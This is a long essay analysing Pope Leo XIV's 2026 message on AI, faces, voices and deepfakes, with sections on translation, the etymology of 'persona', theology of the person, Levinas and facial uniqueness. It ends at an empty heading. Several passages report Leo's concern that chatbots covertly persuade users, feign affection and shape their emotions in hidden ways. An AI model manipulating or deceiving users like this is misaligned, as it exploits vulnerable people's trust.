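# Human Faces, Voices and Deepfakes in Pope Leo XIV's 2026 Communications Message

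## What does the message say about faces and voices?

*Preserving Human Voices and Faces* is Pope Leo XIV's message for the 60th World Day of Social Communications, the day each year when Catholic dioceses focus on the media. He signed the short text, which is about artificial intelligence (AI) and human communication, at the Vatican on 24 January 2026. Leo argues that a face and a voice reveal a unique person, that both are sacred gifts of God, and that AI systems which imitate them interfere with both human relationships and the information people receive. He also writes about social media feeds, people's habit of letting AI think for them, the fate of creative work, bias, inaccurate output and the few companies that control the technology.

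The World Day goes back to the Second Vatican Council, a meeting of Catholic bishops in Rome from 1962 to 1965. In *Inter Mirifica* (1963), a decree on the press, film, radio and television, the bishops called for a yearly day in every diocese for Catholics to learn their responsibilities towards these media, pray, and give money for the Church's own work in them. Pope Paul VI began the custom in 1967. Early messages dealt with television, cinema, video and audio cassettes, as Glatz (2025) recalls in *World Communications Day 2025*. Leo's text came out on the feast of Saint Francis de Sales, the patron saint of journalists, and the Vatican and most dioceses set the day for 17 May 2026, the Sunday before Pentecost, according to Catholic News Service's *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026). That Sunday, Leo again asked for forms of communication that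 respect the truth of the human person, as Cardiel (2026) reported in *Pope Leo XIV*.

Messages like this one rank low among papal documents. Adibuah, in *Why do popes issue papal documents and what are they?*, classes special messages with homilies and weekly talks as "addresses", the most common kind. An encyclical is a teaching letter to the bishops, and usually to the whole Church, and carries "significant doctrinal weight". The Catholic broadcaster EWTN ranks addresses last, but it also quotes the council's teaching that a pope's mind shows partly in how often he repeats a doctrine. Leo has already repeated the central sentence of this message. He quoted it on 22 May in his *Audience with participants in the International Conference “Preserving Human Voices and Faces”* (2026), and added that he hoped his coming encyclical would help to answer the challenge. That encyclical, *Magnifica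 Humanitas*, on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, followed on 25 May, as the Vatican announced in *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026).

Parts of the message do not depend on papal authority. For example, Leo writes that chatbots are surprisingly effective at covert persuasion, which is a factual claim that only evidence can settle.

### The argument in five steps

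Leo makes his case about faces and voices in the five opening paragraphs, before the first subheading. In order, the steps are these:

1. A face and a voice reveal who someone is. Leo calls them "unique, distinctive features of every person" that disclose an "unrepeatable identity", and he adds that they are "the defining elements of every encounter with others". He finds support in the Greek and Latin words for "person", which he connects with the face and with sound. He is making a claim about identity and also a claim about how people meet.

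2. "Faces and voices are sacred." Leo's reason is that they come from a God who speaks. God calls human beings to life through a Word "addressed to us", speaks through the prophets, and finally becomes audible and visible in the voice and face of Jesus. He wants men and women as his "interlocutors", his partners in conversation, and Leo, citing the fourth-century bishop Gregory of Nyssa, writes that the human face bears a reflection of divine love. To preserve a face is therefore to preserve that mark.

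3. AI systems simulate faces and voices, and a good deal more. Leo's list runs in pairs: voices and faces, wisdom and knowledge, consciousness and responsibility, empathy and friendship. It begins with what anyone can see and hear, and it ends with things that people ordinarily recognise in one another by way of a face and a voice.

4. Simulation reaches human relationships as well as information. AI systems interfere with "information ecosystems", and they also "encroach upon the deepest level of communication, that of human relationships". If people meet one another through face and voice, then a machine that can produce both can take a place in the meeting.

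5. "The challenge, therefore, is not technological, but anthropological." In Church usage the last word concerns what a human being is, and has nothing to do with the academic study of cultures. Leo glosses it in the next sentence: "Safeguarding faces and voices ultimately means safeguarding ourselves." In his May address he put it more darkly, and spoke of an "eclipse of the sense of what it means to be human".

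Only the claim that faces and voices are sacred requires belief in God. A reader who sets it aside can still agree that people know one another by face and voice, that machines now produce both, and that this affects how people relate to one another. But that reader loses Leo's reason for revering a face, and probably also his reason for objecting to an imitation that neither deceives nor hurts anyone.

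Calling something unrepeatable seems to conflict with warning that machines repeat it. Leo also writes that each person has an "irreplaceable and inimitable vocation", which shows itself in dealings with others. The most natural reading is that machines can imitate the signs of a person but not the person. A recording that sounds exactly like someone's mother weakens the connection between voice and person that normally lets her children trust what they hear. On this reading, that connection is what needs protection.

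Leo's argument has the least support where it moves from simulation to relationships. He asserts the link in the opening and later illustrates it with chatbots, but he cites no study, and his only footnote is to Gregory. *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026* (2025), a press release issued four months earlier by the Vatican's Dicastery for Communication, does not make this link either. It mentions the simulation of voices and faces only as a means of amplifying disinformation.

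The "therefore" in the last step depends on the harm being more than a technological fix, such as a detector that never missed a fake, could repair. Leo writes of people who substitute AI systems for relationships with others and end up in "a world of mirrors", and someone can do that while knowing that the companion is a machine. He still asks for clear labels on AI content and for regulation, and he writes that the task is to guide digital innovation, not to stop it. The contrast in his sentence is probably about priority, since people have to know what they want to protect before they can choose the tools.

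### Copies of real people and people who do not exist

Leo uses "simulating" for two practices that he never explicitly separates, although they raise different moral questions.

Leo is referring to the copying of actual people when he warns that AI can deceive by fabricating parallel "realities", "usurping our faces and voices". He returns to this near the end of the message, advising readers to protect their photographs and recordings against digital fraud, cyberbullying and deepfakes. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not. A voice clone is artificial speech that sounds like a particular person. Such a copy can harm the people who believe it, and it can harm the person it depicts even if nobody believes it. Leo mentions both harms when he complains that reality is becoming hard to tell from fiction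 and objects that deepfakes "violate people's privacy and intimacy without their consent".

Artificial persons do not imitate any particular human being. Leo writes that people scrolling through their feeds find it increasingly difficult to know whether they are dealing with human beings or with "bots" or "virtual influencers". A bot is an automated account that posts or converses online, often without any sign that it is automated. A virtual influencer is a computer-made character with a face, a name and a social media following, which may be run by people, software or both. Leo gives most space to chatbots, programs that hold a conversation, especially those that use large language models. These models are trained on enormous quantities of text to predict which words come next, which enables them to answer questions and converse in fluent prose.

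Leo says that because these chatbots converse, adapt to the user and mimic, they can imitate human feelings and so simulate a relationship. He grants that this can be entertaining but thinks it is also deceptive, especially for the most vulnerable. He fears that a chatbot that is always present and always affectionate may come to shape its user's emotional states in hidden ways.

An artificial person who resembles no real person doesn't take anyone's face or voice, so objections based on the theft of a likeness don't apply. The case against it has to rest on deception, or on what happens to people who come to prefer such company. There is also no one to ask for consent, whereas a singer can license a copy of her own voice.

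The Vatican had already addressed both deepfakes and AI that is passed off as a person. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Wisdom of the Heart*, his own World Day message, Francis (2024) wrote about deepfake images, which had also targeted him, and about audio that uses a person's voice to say things that person never said. *Antiqua et nova* (2025), a long Vatican note on AI, discusses deepfakes in one chapter and says in another that people should always avoid misrepresenting AI as a person. Leo connects the two concerns through a single account of what a face and a voice are, and he argues that the face and voice themselves need protecting.

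### The Italian text and its translations

The original message is in Italian. The Vatican's press office bulletin of 24 January, *Custodire voci e volti umani* (2026), contains it along with official translations, including the English one quoted above. The *National Catholic Register*, an American Catholic newspaper, published Leo's text as *Pope Leo*, in an English translation of the Polish version. The Catholic news site Exaudi published another English version, Leo XIV's *World Communications Day* (2026), on 25 January. The English versions differ in several words on which the argument depends.

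| Italian original | Literal sense | Official English | *Register* version | Exaudi version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *custodire* (title) | to guard, keep, look after | preserving | protect | safeguarding |
| *appropriandosi* | taking for oneself | usurping | appropriating | appropriating |
| *invadono* | invade | encroach upon | enter | invade |
| *consapevolezza* | awareness | consciousness | awareness | conscience |
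| *algoritmi biochimici* | biochemical algorithms | biochemical formulas | biochemical algorithms | biochemical algorithms |
| *dire la persona* | to say the person | speak for people | re-signify the person | express the person |

*Custodire* matters most, because Leo repeats it where the official translators use different English words. He uses it in the title, in the sentence about "safeguarding ourselves", and in the closing appeal to "cherish" the gift of communication. It describes what a guardian does for someone in his care, while "preserve" can suggest the narrower idea of keeping an object in its present state.

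The Italian repeats two other verbs that the official English translates in different ways. Leo uses *appropriarsi* first for the old human temptation to take the fruit of knowledge without the work, and then for what AI does with faces and voices, so an Italian reader may connect both with the story of Eden. The English has "acquire" in one place and "usurping" in the other. *Invadere* describes both what AI does to human relationships and what an affectionate chatbot does to a person's private life, but the English has "encroach upon" for relationships and "invade" for private life.

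Elsewhere the translation changes a claim of fact. In the official English, chatbots "are excessively 'affectionate'", as if all of them were. Leo's Italian has *resi eccessivamente "affettuosi"*, "made excessively affectionate", which can be read as a warning about products deliberately designed that way. "Consciousness" is also a stronger word than *consapevolezza*, and may suggest to English readers that Leo was entering the debate about whether machines could be conscious. The English replaces "algorithms" with "formulas", so his denial that human beings are a predefined biochemical product loses its comparison with software.

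The last line of the table, "We need faces and voices to speak for people again," comes from the end of the message. In the Italian, Leo wants the face and the voice to go back to *saying* the person, a stranger phrase that is closer to his opening paragraph. The English could instead be read as a call to speak up on behalf of others.

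## Why would a face or a voice stand for a person?

Leo XIV appeals to the Greek and Latin words for "person". The Greek word, *prosōpon*, means "face", and etymologically means what stands before someone's gaze. He derives the Latin word, *persona*, from *per-sonare*, "to sound through". He is right about the origin of the Greek word, but most scholars reject his derivation of the Latin one. Both words also have a long association with masks, which he doesn't mention.

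### The Greek face and the Roman mask

*Prosōpon* already meant "face" in the Homeric poems. *Begriffsklärung* (Günther 2025), a short German study of the ancient words for masks, gives the word's origin as "what lies opposite another's sight", which is close to Leo's gloss. The poet Pindar used it for the front of a building, and later writers used it for the front of an army. The sense "theatre mask" first appears in the fourth century BC, perhaps in a speech that Demosthenes gave in 343. The word came to stand for a whole individual only in the Hellenistic period, the three centuries after Alexander the Great. Leo compresses this history when he writes that the ancient Greeks used the word to define the human person, since for centuries it usually just meant a face.

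The derivation of *persona* from sound is ancient. Aulus Gellius, in his second-century miscellany *Noctes Atticae* (*Attic Nights*), praises the grammarian Gavius Bassus for thinking of it. Bassus reasoned that an actor's mask encloses the whole head and leaves the voice only one narrow way out. He concluded that the mask is called a *persona* because this opening concentrates the voice and makes it clearer and more resonant.

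The derivation of *persōna* from *personāre* has a problem, because the *o* is long in *persōna* but short in *personāre* and *sonāre*. Latin speakers heard these as different sounds, and a noun built on the verb should have kept the short one. Bassus evidently noticed, since the passage in Gellius ends with the claim that the *o* became long "because of the formation of the word". That only restates the problem. More than three centuries later, Boethius wrote in *A Treatise Against Eutyches and Nestorius* that the descent from *sonus*, "sound", becomes clear if the accent moves one syllable back. But Latin words take their accent on the second-last syllable when that syllable is long, so he was in effect asking his readers to pronounce the word as if its *o* were short.

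Linguists now prefer an Etruscan origin for *persona*, according to Günther. In the Tomb of the Augurs at Tarquinia, north-west of Rome, a painter of the sixth century BC labelled a masked man *phersu*. Penn Museum's *Etruscan Athletics* describes him as wearing a red mask with a long black beard and holding a dog, or possibly a wolf, on a long leash while it bites an opponent who has a sack over his head. The label seems to name a type of masked performer rather than an individual. Adding the suffix *-na*, which many linguists read as a possessive, gives something like "what belongs to the phersu", meaning his mask. This reconstruction rests on very few inscriptions in a language scholars only partly understand, so it is less secure than the case against Bassus. An older proposal, that *persona* is a worn-down form of *prosōpon*, failed mainly because nobody could explain what had happened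 to the third syllable.

The earliest known use of the word *persona* in Latin literature is in Plautus's comedy *The Persian*. A man disguised as a Persian has tricked Dordalus, a pimp, into buying a woman who is not really a slave. Dordalus calls on the gods to destroy that Persian, all Persians, and all *personae*. Scholars disagree about whether he means masks or the people who wear them, but in both readings he is cursing a disguise.

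### Does the argument need the etymology?

A mask shows a face that does not belong to its wearer. Any competent actor could put on the mask of Medea and play her, so different people could wear the same *persona*, in the original sense of the word, and it would hide each wearer's real face. Boethius explained the Greek word as a name for things that actors place over the face to hide it from the audience. If the origin of a word could settle what a person is, *persona* would count against Leo, because it would suggest that a person is a part in a play, which somebody else can take over.

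Bassus's derivation would not help Leo much even if it were correct, because it concerns resonance. A good mask makes any actor's voice carry, whereas Leo is thinking of the "unmistakable" sound of one particular voice. His claim is also stronger in the Vatican's Italian original, where the Latin word "includes" sound, than in the official English translation, where it "evokes the idea of" sound. The English claim can be true without the etymology, since people may hear *sonare* in *persona* whatever the word's real origin, as educated Romans did.

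But word origins don't settle questions of this kind. "Muscle" comes from the Latin for "little mouse", which has no bearing on anatomy. Leo's claim is about what happens when people meet, and it would be just as true or false if the Romans had called a person something else. He introduces the two words by saying that the ancients "understood this well", but the early history of the words doesn't show that they did, so he loses that support for his claim.

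Without the etymology, Leo's claim rests on ordinary experience, which mostly supports it, but he goes too far in applying it to every encounter. Deaf people who sign to each other meet without voices, many deafblind people recognise their friends by touch, and people have fallen in love by letter. Face and voice are the usual way people come to know one another, and for most people the most important one. That is enough to justify a warning about machines that imitate faces and voices, though it is a weaker claim than Leo's.

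The Orthodox theologian John Zizioulas thinks the theatrical mask is part of the history of the idea of the person. In *Personhood and Being*, the first chapter of his book *Being as Communion*, he argues that Greek philosophers saw the world as a rational harmony in which the individual counted for little. The hero of a tragedy rebels against that order and loses. The actor behind the mask, and the spectator with him, briefly experienced being free, unique and unrepeatable. Yet this identity was added to a man and had no bearing on what he really was. The Roman *persona* was similarly a role in social or legal life, and one man could have several. Zizioulas thinks the ancient world could point towards the person but could not make the person a basic part of reality.

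### From a role to someone irreplaceable

According to the *Catholic Encyclopedia* article on New Advent, *persona* first meant the actor's mask, then the role, then any character "on the stage of life", and finally, in everyday usage, any individual. Leo's "unrepeatable identity" means more than that. Christian theologians developed much of this further meaning while trying to explain how God could be one and yet be Father, Son and Spirit, and how Jesus could be both God and man.

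Joseph Ratzinger, later Pope Benedict XVI, traced the idea of a person to a way of reading. Ancient literary scholars had noticed that poets put speeches into the mouths of characters as well as narrating events, and they worked out who was speaking in each passage. Following the historian Carl Andresen, Ratzinger (1990) argues in *Concerning the notion of person in theology* that early Christians read the Bible with the same question in mind. They asked who is speaking, and to whom, in verses such as "Let us make man" in Genesis and "The Lord said to my Lord" in Psalm 110. Justin, a Christian writer of the second century, answered that when the prophets speak as if in the *prosōpon* of another, the real speaker is the divine Word. Literary scholars treated the speaker as a device, but Justin believed the speaker existed. About fifty years later Tertullian, who wrote in Latin, used such verses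 to argue that Father, Son and Spirit are distinct, and he gave Western Christianity its formula of one substance in three persons.

Ratzinger concedes that these readings of particular verses are outdated, and he suggests in a note that the method may have come from the rabbis rather than from Greek literary scholarship. He also writes that *prosōpon* originally meant a role or a mask, which Günther's evidence contradicts. If his main point holds, it gives Leo a better connection between voice and person than *per-sonare* does. On this account, a person speaks to someone who can answer, whatever the voice sounds like. Leo describes human beings the same way when he writes that God wanted them as interlocutors.

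Greek-speaking theologians distrusted *prosōpon* because it still suggested the stage. Three *prosōpa* might mean one God playing three parts, a view the Church rejected as Sabellianism. They preferred *hypostasis*, a word for the concrete reality of a thing, but many people used it interchangeably with *ousia*, "substance", and three substances sounded like three gods. In the fourth century Basil of Caesarea and his fellow theologians from Cappadocia, in today's Turkey, separated the two terms. They described God as one *ousia* in three *hypostaseis*, each of them a person. Zizioulas calls this a revolution in Greek philosophy because personhood had been something added to a being that already existed, like an actor's mask, and now the person was the being itself.

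In his treatise for the dispute about Christ, written in the early sixth century, Boethius defined a person as an individual substance of a rational nature. This became the standard definition in the West. A "substance" exists in its own right, unlike a colour or a smile, which has to belong to something. "Individual" rules out general kinds such as humanity, and "rational" rules out stones and animals. Boethius still told the story of the masks, and he supposed that the word had spread from stage characters to all people whom others could recognise by their particular characteristics. But his definition does not require that a person be recognisable, so a person who satisfies it could be invisible and silent. It also does not explain why one rational individual could not replace another.

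*Boethius's Definition of the Person in Context* reports that theologians and secular scholars have criticised virtually every element of this definition in the last hundred years, but finds Boethius's own understanding richer than his critics suppose. One critic was Ratzinger, whom the blogger Connor (2006) quotes as saying that the idea of the person as an individual substance "must be criticized as entirely insufficient". A substance stands by itself, but the Father is Father only in relation to the Son, so Ratzinger holds that the persons in God simply are relations. He extends this idea to human beings, who in his view come to themselves only by going out towards someone else, and finally towards God. He thinks Augustine obstructed this extension by looking for the likeness of the Trinity inside a single mind. Gacka (2023), in *The Relational Personalism of Joseph Ratzinger/Benedict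 XVI*, connects the idea with Ratzinger's student reading after the Second World War, above all Martin Buber, the Jewish philosopher of the relation between "I" and "You".

Zizioulas also puts relation first, and by relation he means love. He writes that a person wants not just to exist but to exist as "a concrete, unique and unrepeatable entity". This uniqueness comes from love, which singles someone out, rather than from human nature, which everybody shares. Outside the communion of love, he says, a person becomes a thing, without a name and "without a face". Of these accounts, his is the closest in vocabulary to Leo's opening paragraph.

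If relationships make someone a person, an abandoned newborn or an old man whom everyone has forgotten would seem to be less of a person than a popular neighbour. Ratzinger and Zizioulas can both reply that God's relation to such people never lapses, but a reader who does not believe in God will need another reason to count them as full persons. The view also has a logical difficulty, since a relation normally requires someone to be in it. Zizioulas seems to have felt this difficulty. The John Zizioulas Foundation's page *Personhood* records that he first equated personhood with relation and later wrote that persons are "concrete particulars in relation to each other".

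Other critics dispute the history. Papanikolaou, who defends Zizioulas, agrees that it would be hard to find a theology of personhood like Zizioulas's in the early Church Fathers, or one like that of Vladimir Lossky, another modern Orthodox theologian. He argues only that their accounts are consistent with what the Fathers taught. The idea that love makes a person unrepeatable may be true, but in this developed form it probably owes as much to twentieth-century thinkers as to fourth-century ones.

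### Levinas and the face that no picture contains

Emmanuel Levinas, a French-Jewish philosopher who survived the Holocaust, put the face at the centre of ethics without relying on any doctrine of the Trinity. He held that meeting a face places us under an obligation that we did not choose and can never finish fulfilling. The UnPopulist's *AI's Facelessness Risks Soullessness—and With It Liberalism* (2026), an essay in which a rabbi reads Levinas alongside Leo's encyclical, quotes Levinas as saying that "the more I respond to it, the more the demands grow".

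In *Totality and Infinity*, excerpted in the University of Texas' *Levinas Quotations*, Levinas uses "face" to mean the way another person exceeds any idea one has of them, not their eyes, nose and mouth. The face in this sense is not "a set of qualities forming an image", and it keeps overflowing whatever image it leaves behind. In *Ethics and Infinity* he contrasts it with the facts in a passport, such as a profession or a father's name. Bernhard Waldenfels, in *Levinas and the face of the other*, distinguishes two senses of the word. The ordinary sense is the front of the head, which is all that a passport photograph records. The emphatic sense is the bodily presence of another person who looks at us or appeals to us.

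Leo, by contrast, thinks that the features themselves reveal the person, and that God became visible in the face of Jesus. Levinas would object. Taylor explains in *Hard, Dry Eyes and Eyes That Weep* that Levinas set a Jewish tradition in which God is heard against the Greek love of visible form, and thought that Christianity had repeated the Greek desire to see God by making the Word flesh. The two positions may be closer than that suggests. *Verantwortung als Theosis* finds that Levinas and the theology of icons both refuse to treat a face as an object. A Christian who venerates an icon of Christ does not think that the paint contains him.

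The difference matters for deepfakes. If Levinas is right, a forger can copy the image but never the face, because the face was not in the image. But that removes a reason for guarding photographs and recordings, which Leo explicitly asks people to do. Leo's argument therefore needs features to matter more than they do for Levinas.

Levinas can, however, account for encounters that Leo's opening sentence leaves out. Someone who has been disfigured in an accident, or who communicates only by touch, has a face in Levinas's sense as fully as anyone. The rabbi in The UnPopulist reads the idea this way, finding the face of another in laughter, hands and even the smell of food, all "more palpable without sight".

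### Are faces and voices really unique?

Leo's opening claim that faces and voices are unique can be taken to mean that no two people have the same ones. Identical twins are a familiar counterexample, and strangers can look nearly the same. Joshi and colleagues (2022), in *Look-alike humans identified by facial recognition algorithms show genetic similarities*, studied 32 pairs of unrelated doubles whom the Canadian photographer François Brunelle had found for a portrait project. They tested the portraits with three facial recognition systems, and all three grouped the two doubles together in 16 pairs. When they compared DNA, the doubles in 9 of those 16 pairs also grouped together genetically, although they had no known family connection.

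The study shows that strong resemblance occurs between strangers and is partly due to shared genetic variants, which nobody owns. It can't show how common doubles are, because Brunelle had chosen these people for looking alike. A match between two portraits also doesn't mean that a friend would confuse the two people in a room.

Voices add a further complication because one person's voice is never quite the same twice. People whisper, laugh, catch colds, and talk differently to a baby than to a colleague. In *How many voices did you hear?*, Lavan, Burston and Garrido (2019) took varied clips of two speakers from a popular television show and asked listeners to sort them by speaker. They repeated the test with three separate groups. Listeners who did not know the show heard more speakers than those who did, and often took clips of one speaker for clips of different people. Mixing up the two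 speakers was much less of a problem.

So a voice is "unmistakable" mainly to those who already know it. This weakens Leo's point less than it might seem to, because the certainty he describes comes from the relationship as well as from the sound. A child who recognises her mother from one word on the telephone draws on years of acquaintance.

### Resembling someone and being someone

Any number of people can resemble one another to varying degrees, but identity has no degrees, and each person is identical only to herself. Two sisters may look so alike that their teachers can't tell them apart, but they are still two people. A person also keeps her identity when her face changes, as when a transplant patient has features that come partly from a dead donor.

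People say that parents live on in the faces of their children. Zizioulas answers that the parents' features recur, but this preserves the species, not the mother or the father. The Foundation's *Personhood* generalises the point in his terms, saying that height, beauty, virtue and intelligence are properties and that a person is not a collection of them. Doxastakis applies this to machines in *Personhood and artificial intelligence*. AI may imitate intelligence and behaviour, he writes, but there is no "who" behind what it does. He asserts this on theological grounds and offers no test for it, though the distinction he relies on, between having the properties of a person and being someone, does not require his theology.

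Leo's message depends on each person's identity, not on how distinctive their features are. Hardly anyone believes that a twin is worth less than an only child, or that a very good voice clone reduces the worth of the singer it imitates, yet both would be true if people owed their worth to distinctive features. The evidence about doubles therefore does not undermine his "unrepeatable identity", although it does count against the literal claim that the features themselves are unique.

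Being one particular thing and no other is not enough either, since that is true of every pebble on a beach and nobody reveres a pebble for it. Another pebble will usually do just as well. But parents who have lost a child would not accept a perfect double as a replacement, because they loved that child, with that history, and not a set of qualities the double also has. Leo's word for this is "irreplaceable", which he applies to a vocation that grows out of a person's lived experience, something even identical twins do not share.

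Features still matter, because they are the only access anyone has to a person. Friends recognize one another by a face and a voice that could, in principle, have been somebody else's, much as a bank relies on a signature that a forger could copy. Features don't need to be unique for this to work, as long as a given face or voice nearly always identifies the same person in ordinary life.

It also follows that looking like someone else does not in itself wrong them. A stranger who happens to look exactly like a bank's customer has taken nothing from the customer, and the stranger's face is just as much her own. She does wrong the customer if she poses as her to get her money from the bank.

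## In what sense are faces and voices sacred?

A sacred thing belongs to God in a way that limits what people may do with it. Leo XIV does not define "sacred" in his message, but he bases the sacredness of faces and voices on the Bible's account of a God who speaks.

### A God who speaks

In the first chapter of the Bible, God creates the world by speaking. He says "Let there be light", and there is light. On the sixth day he says "Let us make man in our image, after our likeness", and creates man and woman. Genesis doesn't explain what this image is, and Christians have looked for it in reason, free will, love, and humanity's rule over the other animals. *Dignitas Infinita* (2024), a declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal office, the Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, takes "image" to mean the dignity of man and woman, who represent God in the world, rather than the soul or its intellectual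 abilities. It also teaches that the body shares in the image, because body and soul form an inseparable unity. Leo's argument about faces and voices depends on the body sharing in the image, because a soul can't be seen or heard.

Leo himself emphasizes speech. In Genesis, God talks to the man and woman he has made. His first question to them, after they have disobeyed him and are hiding, is "Where are you?" Leo's word "interlocutors" describes this relationship, in which God speaks and people can answer or refuse to. They don't have to speak well to answer. When God sends Moses to confront Pharaoh, Moses objects that he is slow of speech. God replies that he made the human mouth, and that Moses's brother Aaron can speak for him.

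In later books of the Bible God speaks mainly through prophets and remains invisible. *First Apology Against Those Who Attack the Divine Images*, John of Damascus's eighth-century defence of religious pictures, quotes Moses reminding the Israelites that at Mount Horeb they "saw no form; there was only a voice". Christians believe that this changed with Jesus. The Gospel of John calls him the Word of God, who "became flesh", and the First Letter of John opens with what its writers have heard, seen and touched. Leo cites that opening when he writes that "we too have heard and seen this Word". He leaves out touch, which would have let him include people who can neither see nor hear.

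The New Testament does not describe Jesus's features, so Christians have never needed to know what his face looked like to revere it. Their reverence also does not make flesh itself divine. John of Damascus honoured the wood of the cross and the ink in a Gospel book because God had worked through them, and he wrote of matter like this, "I honor it, but not as God." A human face can be sacred in the same derived sense. It is skin and muscle, but God gave it to someone he wants to speak with, and other people meet that person through it.

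### What Gregory of Nyssa wrote

Leo goes further when he writes that God imprinted a reflection of divine love "on our faces". He cites Gregory of Nyssa's *The Making of Man* in support. Gregory wrote the book in about 379, soon after the death of his brother Basil of Caesarea, whose sermons on the creation had ended before reaching the creation of human beings.

The passage from Gregory in Leo's footnote is partly a paraphrase, although it is in quotation marks; the footnote introduces the reference with "cf." The opening, on humanity's "regal character", condenses chapter 4, where Gregory says God fitted human nature for kingship through the soul and also through "the very form of the body". The middle, on love, comes from chapter 5. The ending, in which people recognise and show their dignity through love, is in neither chapter. Leo repeats its phrase "a reflection of divine love" in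 his main text, so the words closest to his claim about faces are probably not Gregory's.

CCEL's *That man is a likeness of the Divine sovereignty* gives Chapter 5 in a nineteenth-century English translation. Gregory begins the chapter by stating that God's beauty has no shape or colour. He then compares God to a painter. Just as an artist copies a human form with matching paints, God painted a portrait of himself when he made human beings, using virtues as his colours. Gregory means purity, freedom from passion, blessedness and distance from all evil, not red, white or the touch of black that paints "the eyebrow and the eye".

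He lists other resemblances. God is mind and word, and human beings have understanding and words. God is love, and "the Fashioner of our nature has made this to be our feature too". God sees and hears everything, and people also perceive things by sight and hearing. A Latin manuscript in the Bodleian Library at Oxford gives the chapter the title "How the human soul is made in the image of God".

The chapter does mention a face in the original Greek. Elpenor's *That Man is a Likeness of the Divine Sovereignty*, which sets the Greek beside the same English version, has *prosōpon* ("face") where the English has "feature". Gregory wrote that God made love our *prosōpon*, the same word that Leo explains in his opening paragraph, so Leo's phrase "on our faces" has some basis in the Greek.

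The two men still make different claims. Leo thinks that God put a reflection of love on our faces, whereas Gregory writes that love itself is our face. Gregory's chapter is about portraits, so he probably means that people recognise God in his portrait by its love, as they recognise the sitter in an ordinary portrait by the face. He next quotes a Bible verse that supports this reading, in which Jesus says that everyone will know his disciples by their love for one another. On this reading, whether someone has this face depends on whether they love others, not on how they look.

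Gregory adds that where love is absent, "the whole stamp of the likeness is transformed". Leo, by contrast, calls the mark "indelible". Many Christian writers would reconcile them by distinguishing "image" from "likeness" in Genesis. Kalimniou's *‘Magnifica Humanitas’ and the Orthodox vision of the human person* describes the image as a permanent gift and the likeness as a destiny that people approach through communion with God. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith finds the distinction in Irenaeus, a second-century bishop, and in John of Damascus. The distinction does not help much with Gregory's sentence, because the Greek word translated there as "likeness" is *eikōn*, which means "image".

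Gregory of Nyssa offers a better solution in chapter 16. He observes that an imitation which departs from its subject is "something else, and no longer an image", and asks how mortal people who live with evil can be the image of an immortal and sinless God. He begins his answer by taking "man" in "God created man" to mean all mankind. In his view, God foresaw everyone who would ever live, and the image belongs to that whole, from the first person to the last, and equally to each of them. At the end of the book, Gregory compares human growth to a sculptor's work, in which the figure is faint at first and becomes clear only as the sculptor cuts away the stone. If the image is a work that God has not yet finished, lack of love can temporarily disfigure it without permanently destroying it.

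This solution is a problem for Leo, because an image that everyone bears equally can't be what makes one face different from another. In *On Those Who Have Fallen Asleep*, a short work about death, Gregory even suggests that after the resurrection the features that now distinguish us will give way to a form we all share. Gregory gives Leo a reason to value every face equally, but not to value the features that make each one distinctive.

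### Why revere the face, if the image is love?

A critic can fairly say that Gregory, whom Leo cites for support, weakens Leo's argument. Gregory finds God's likeness in love, mind and virtue, none of which a camera or a microphone can record. Software that copies somebody's face copies none of them, so on Gregory's account it doesn't affect the image of God.

Leo's best answer is that people show love with their faces and voices. A baby learns from a smile and a tone of voice that someone loves her, long before she understands a word. Gregory lays the groundwork for this answer in later chapters. He thinks the mind is invisible and could share nothing with others unless the body made the mind's movements known, and he compares the body to an instrument that a musician plays. He also argues that human beings can speak because they have hands. An animal without hands needs a mouth shaped for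 grazing or tearing, whereas hands leave the human mouth free to form words. These chapters support Leo better than the one he cites, though they support his claim about the voice more than his claim about the face.

On this answer, the face matters because it expresses love. But people also show love by cooking, writing letters or sitting at a bedside, and a swindler can smile warmly at someone he means to rob. If faces are sacred because they can express love, then hands are sacred too. Leo could accept that and still have a practical reason to single out faces and voices, since AI systems imitate them far more than they imitate hands.

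Some people, however, cannot express anything through a face or a voice. A stroke can leave a face without expression, and some people never speak. The Dicastery teaches that everyone has the same intrinsic dignity "regardless of whether or not they can express it". Its declaration takes the word "infinite" from a talk that Pope John Paul II gave to people with disabilities in 1980. The Dicastery also holds that people deserve even more respect and love when they are weak or suffering, "even to the point of losing the human 'figure'". Christians have a particular reason to think so, because they apply to Jesus a passage in Isaiah about a servant of God whose appearance was so marred that he hardly looked human, and from whom others hid their faces.

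A face is sacred because of the person it belongs to. A woman's face is just as sacred after a fire has changed it, because it is still hers. "Faces and voices are sacred" is most defensible as shorthand for the sacredness of the person, since a claim about physical features would leave out the people whom the Church most wants to include.

### What a deepfake can damage

If nothing can take away a person's dignity, it isn't obvious what a forger takes. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith distinguishes four senses of "dignity", and only one of them, ontological dignity, can never be lost.

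| Kind of dignity | What it means | What a deepfake can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ontological | The worth a person has simply by existing, as someone whom God wills, creates and loves | Nothing |
| Moral | How a person uses their freedom | Make the victim seem to have acted badly, while the forger lowers his own |
| Social | Living conditions fit for a human being | Cost the victim a job or a home |
| Existential | Whether a person can live with peace, joy and hope | Cause lasting shame or fear |

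None of these senses quite covers a person's reputation. Social dignity, as the Dicastery defines it, concerns conditions such as extreme poverty, and moral dignity concerns what a person has actually done. A teacher whose pupils circulate a fake sexual video of her may keep her job, her home and a clear conscience, but lose the respect of many people in her town. The Dicastery regards such harm as an offence against dignity, since it discusses slander, fake news and cyberbullying under the heading "Digital Violence". To explain why, it would need a fifth sense of dignity that covers how other people see someone.

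An act can also violate a dignity that it doesn't reduce. The Dicastery counts torture, human trafficking and sexual abuse as violations, and it writes that abuse victims experience "real wounds in their human dignity", but it denies that anyone's ontological dignity can disappear. Similarly, a man who refuses to repay a loan wrongs the lender because he still owes the money. Someone who makes a sexual deepfake of a woman wrongs her because she still has the worth that he ignored.

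This also clarifies what Leo wants to preserve. An indelible mark can't be erased, but other people can stop noticing it. The "eclipse" he spoke of in May suits this reading, since an eclipse hides the sun without harming it. The tradition also asks for more than protection. Kalimniou, writing about Leo's encyclical from an Orthodox point of view, argues that human dignity needs fulfilment as well. Someone whose face was never copied might still never have learned to love, which Gregory would probably consider a greater loss than being copied.

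### How an image is connected to the person it shows

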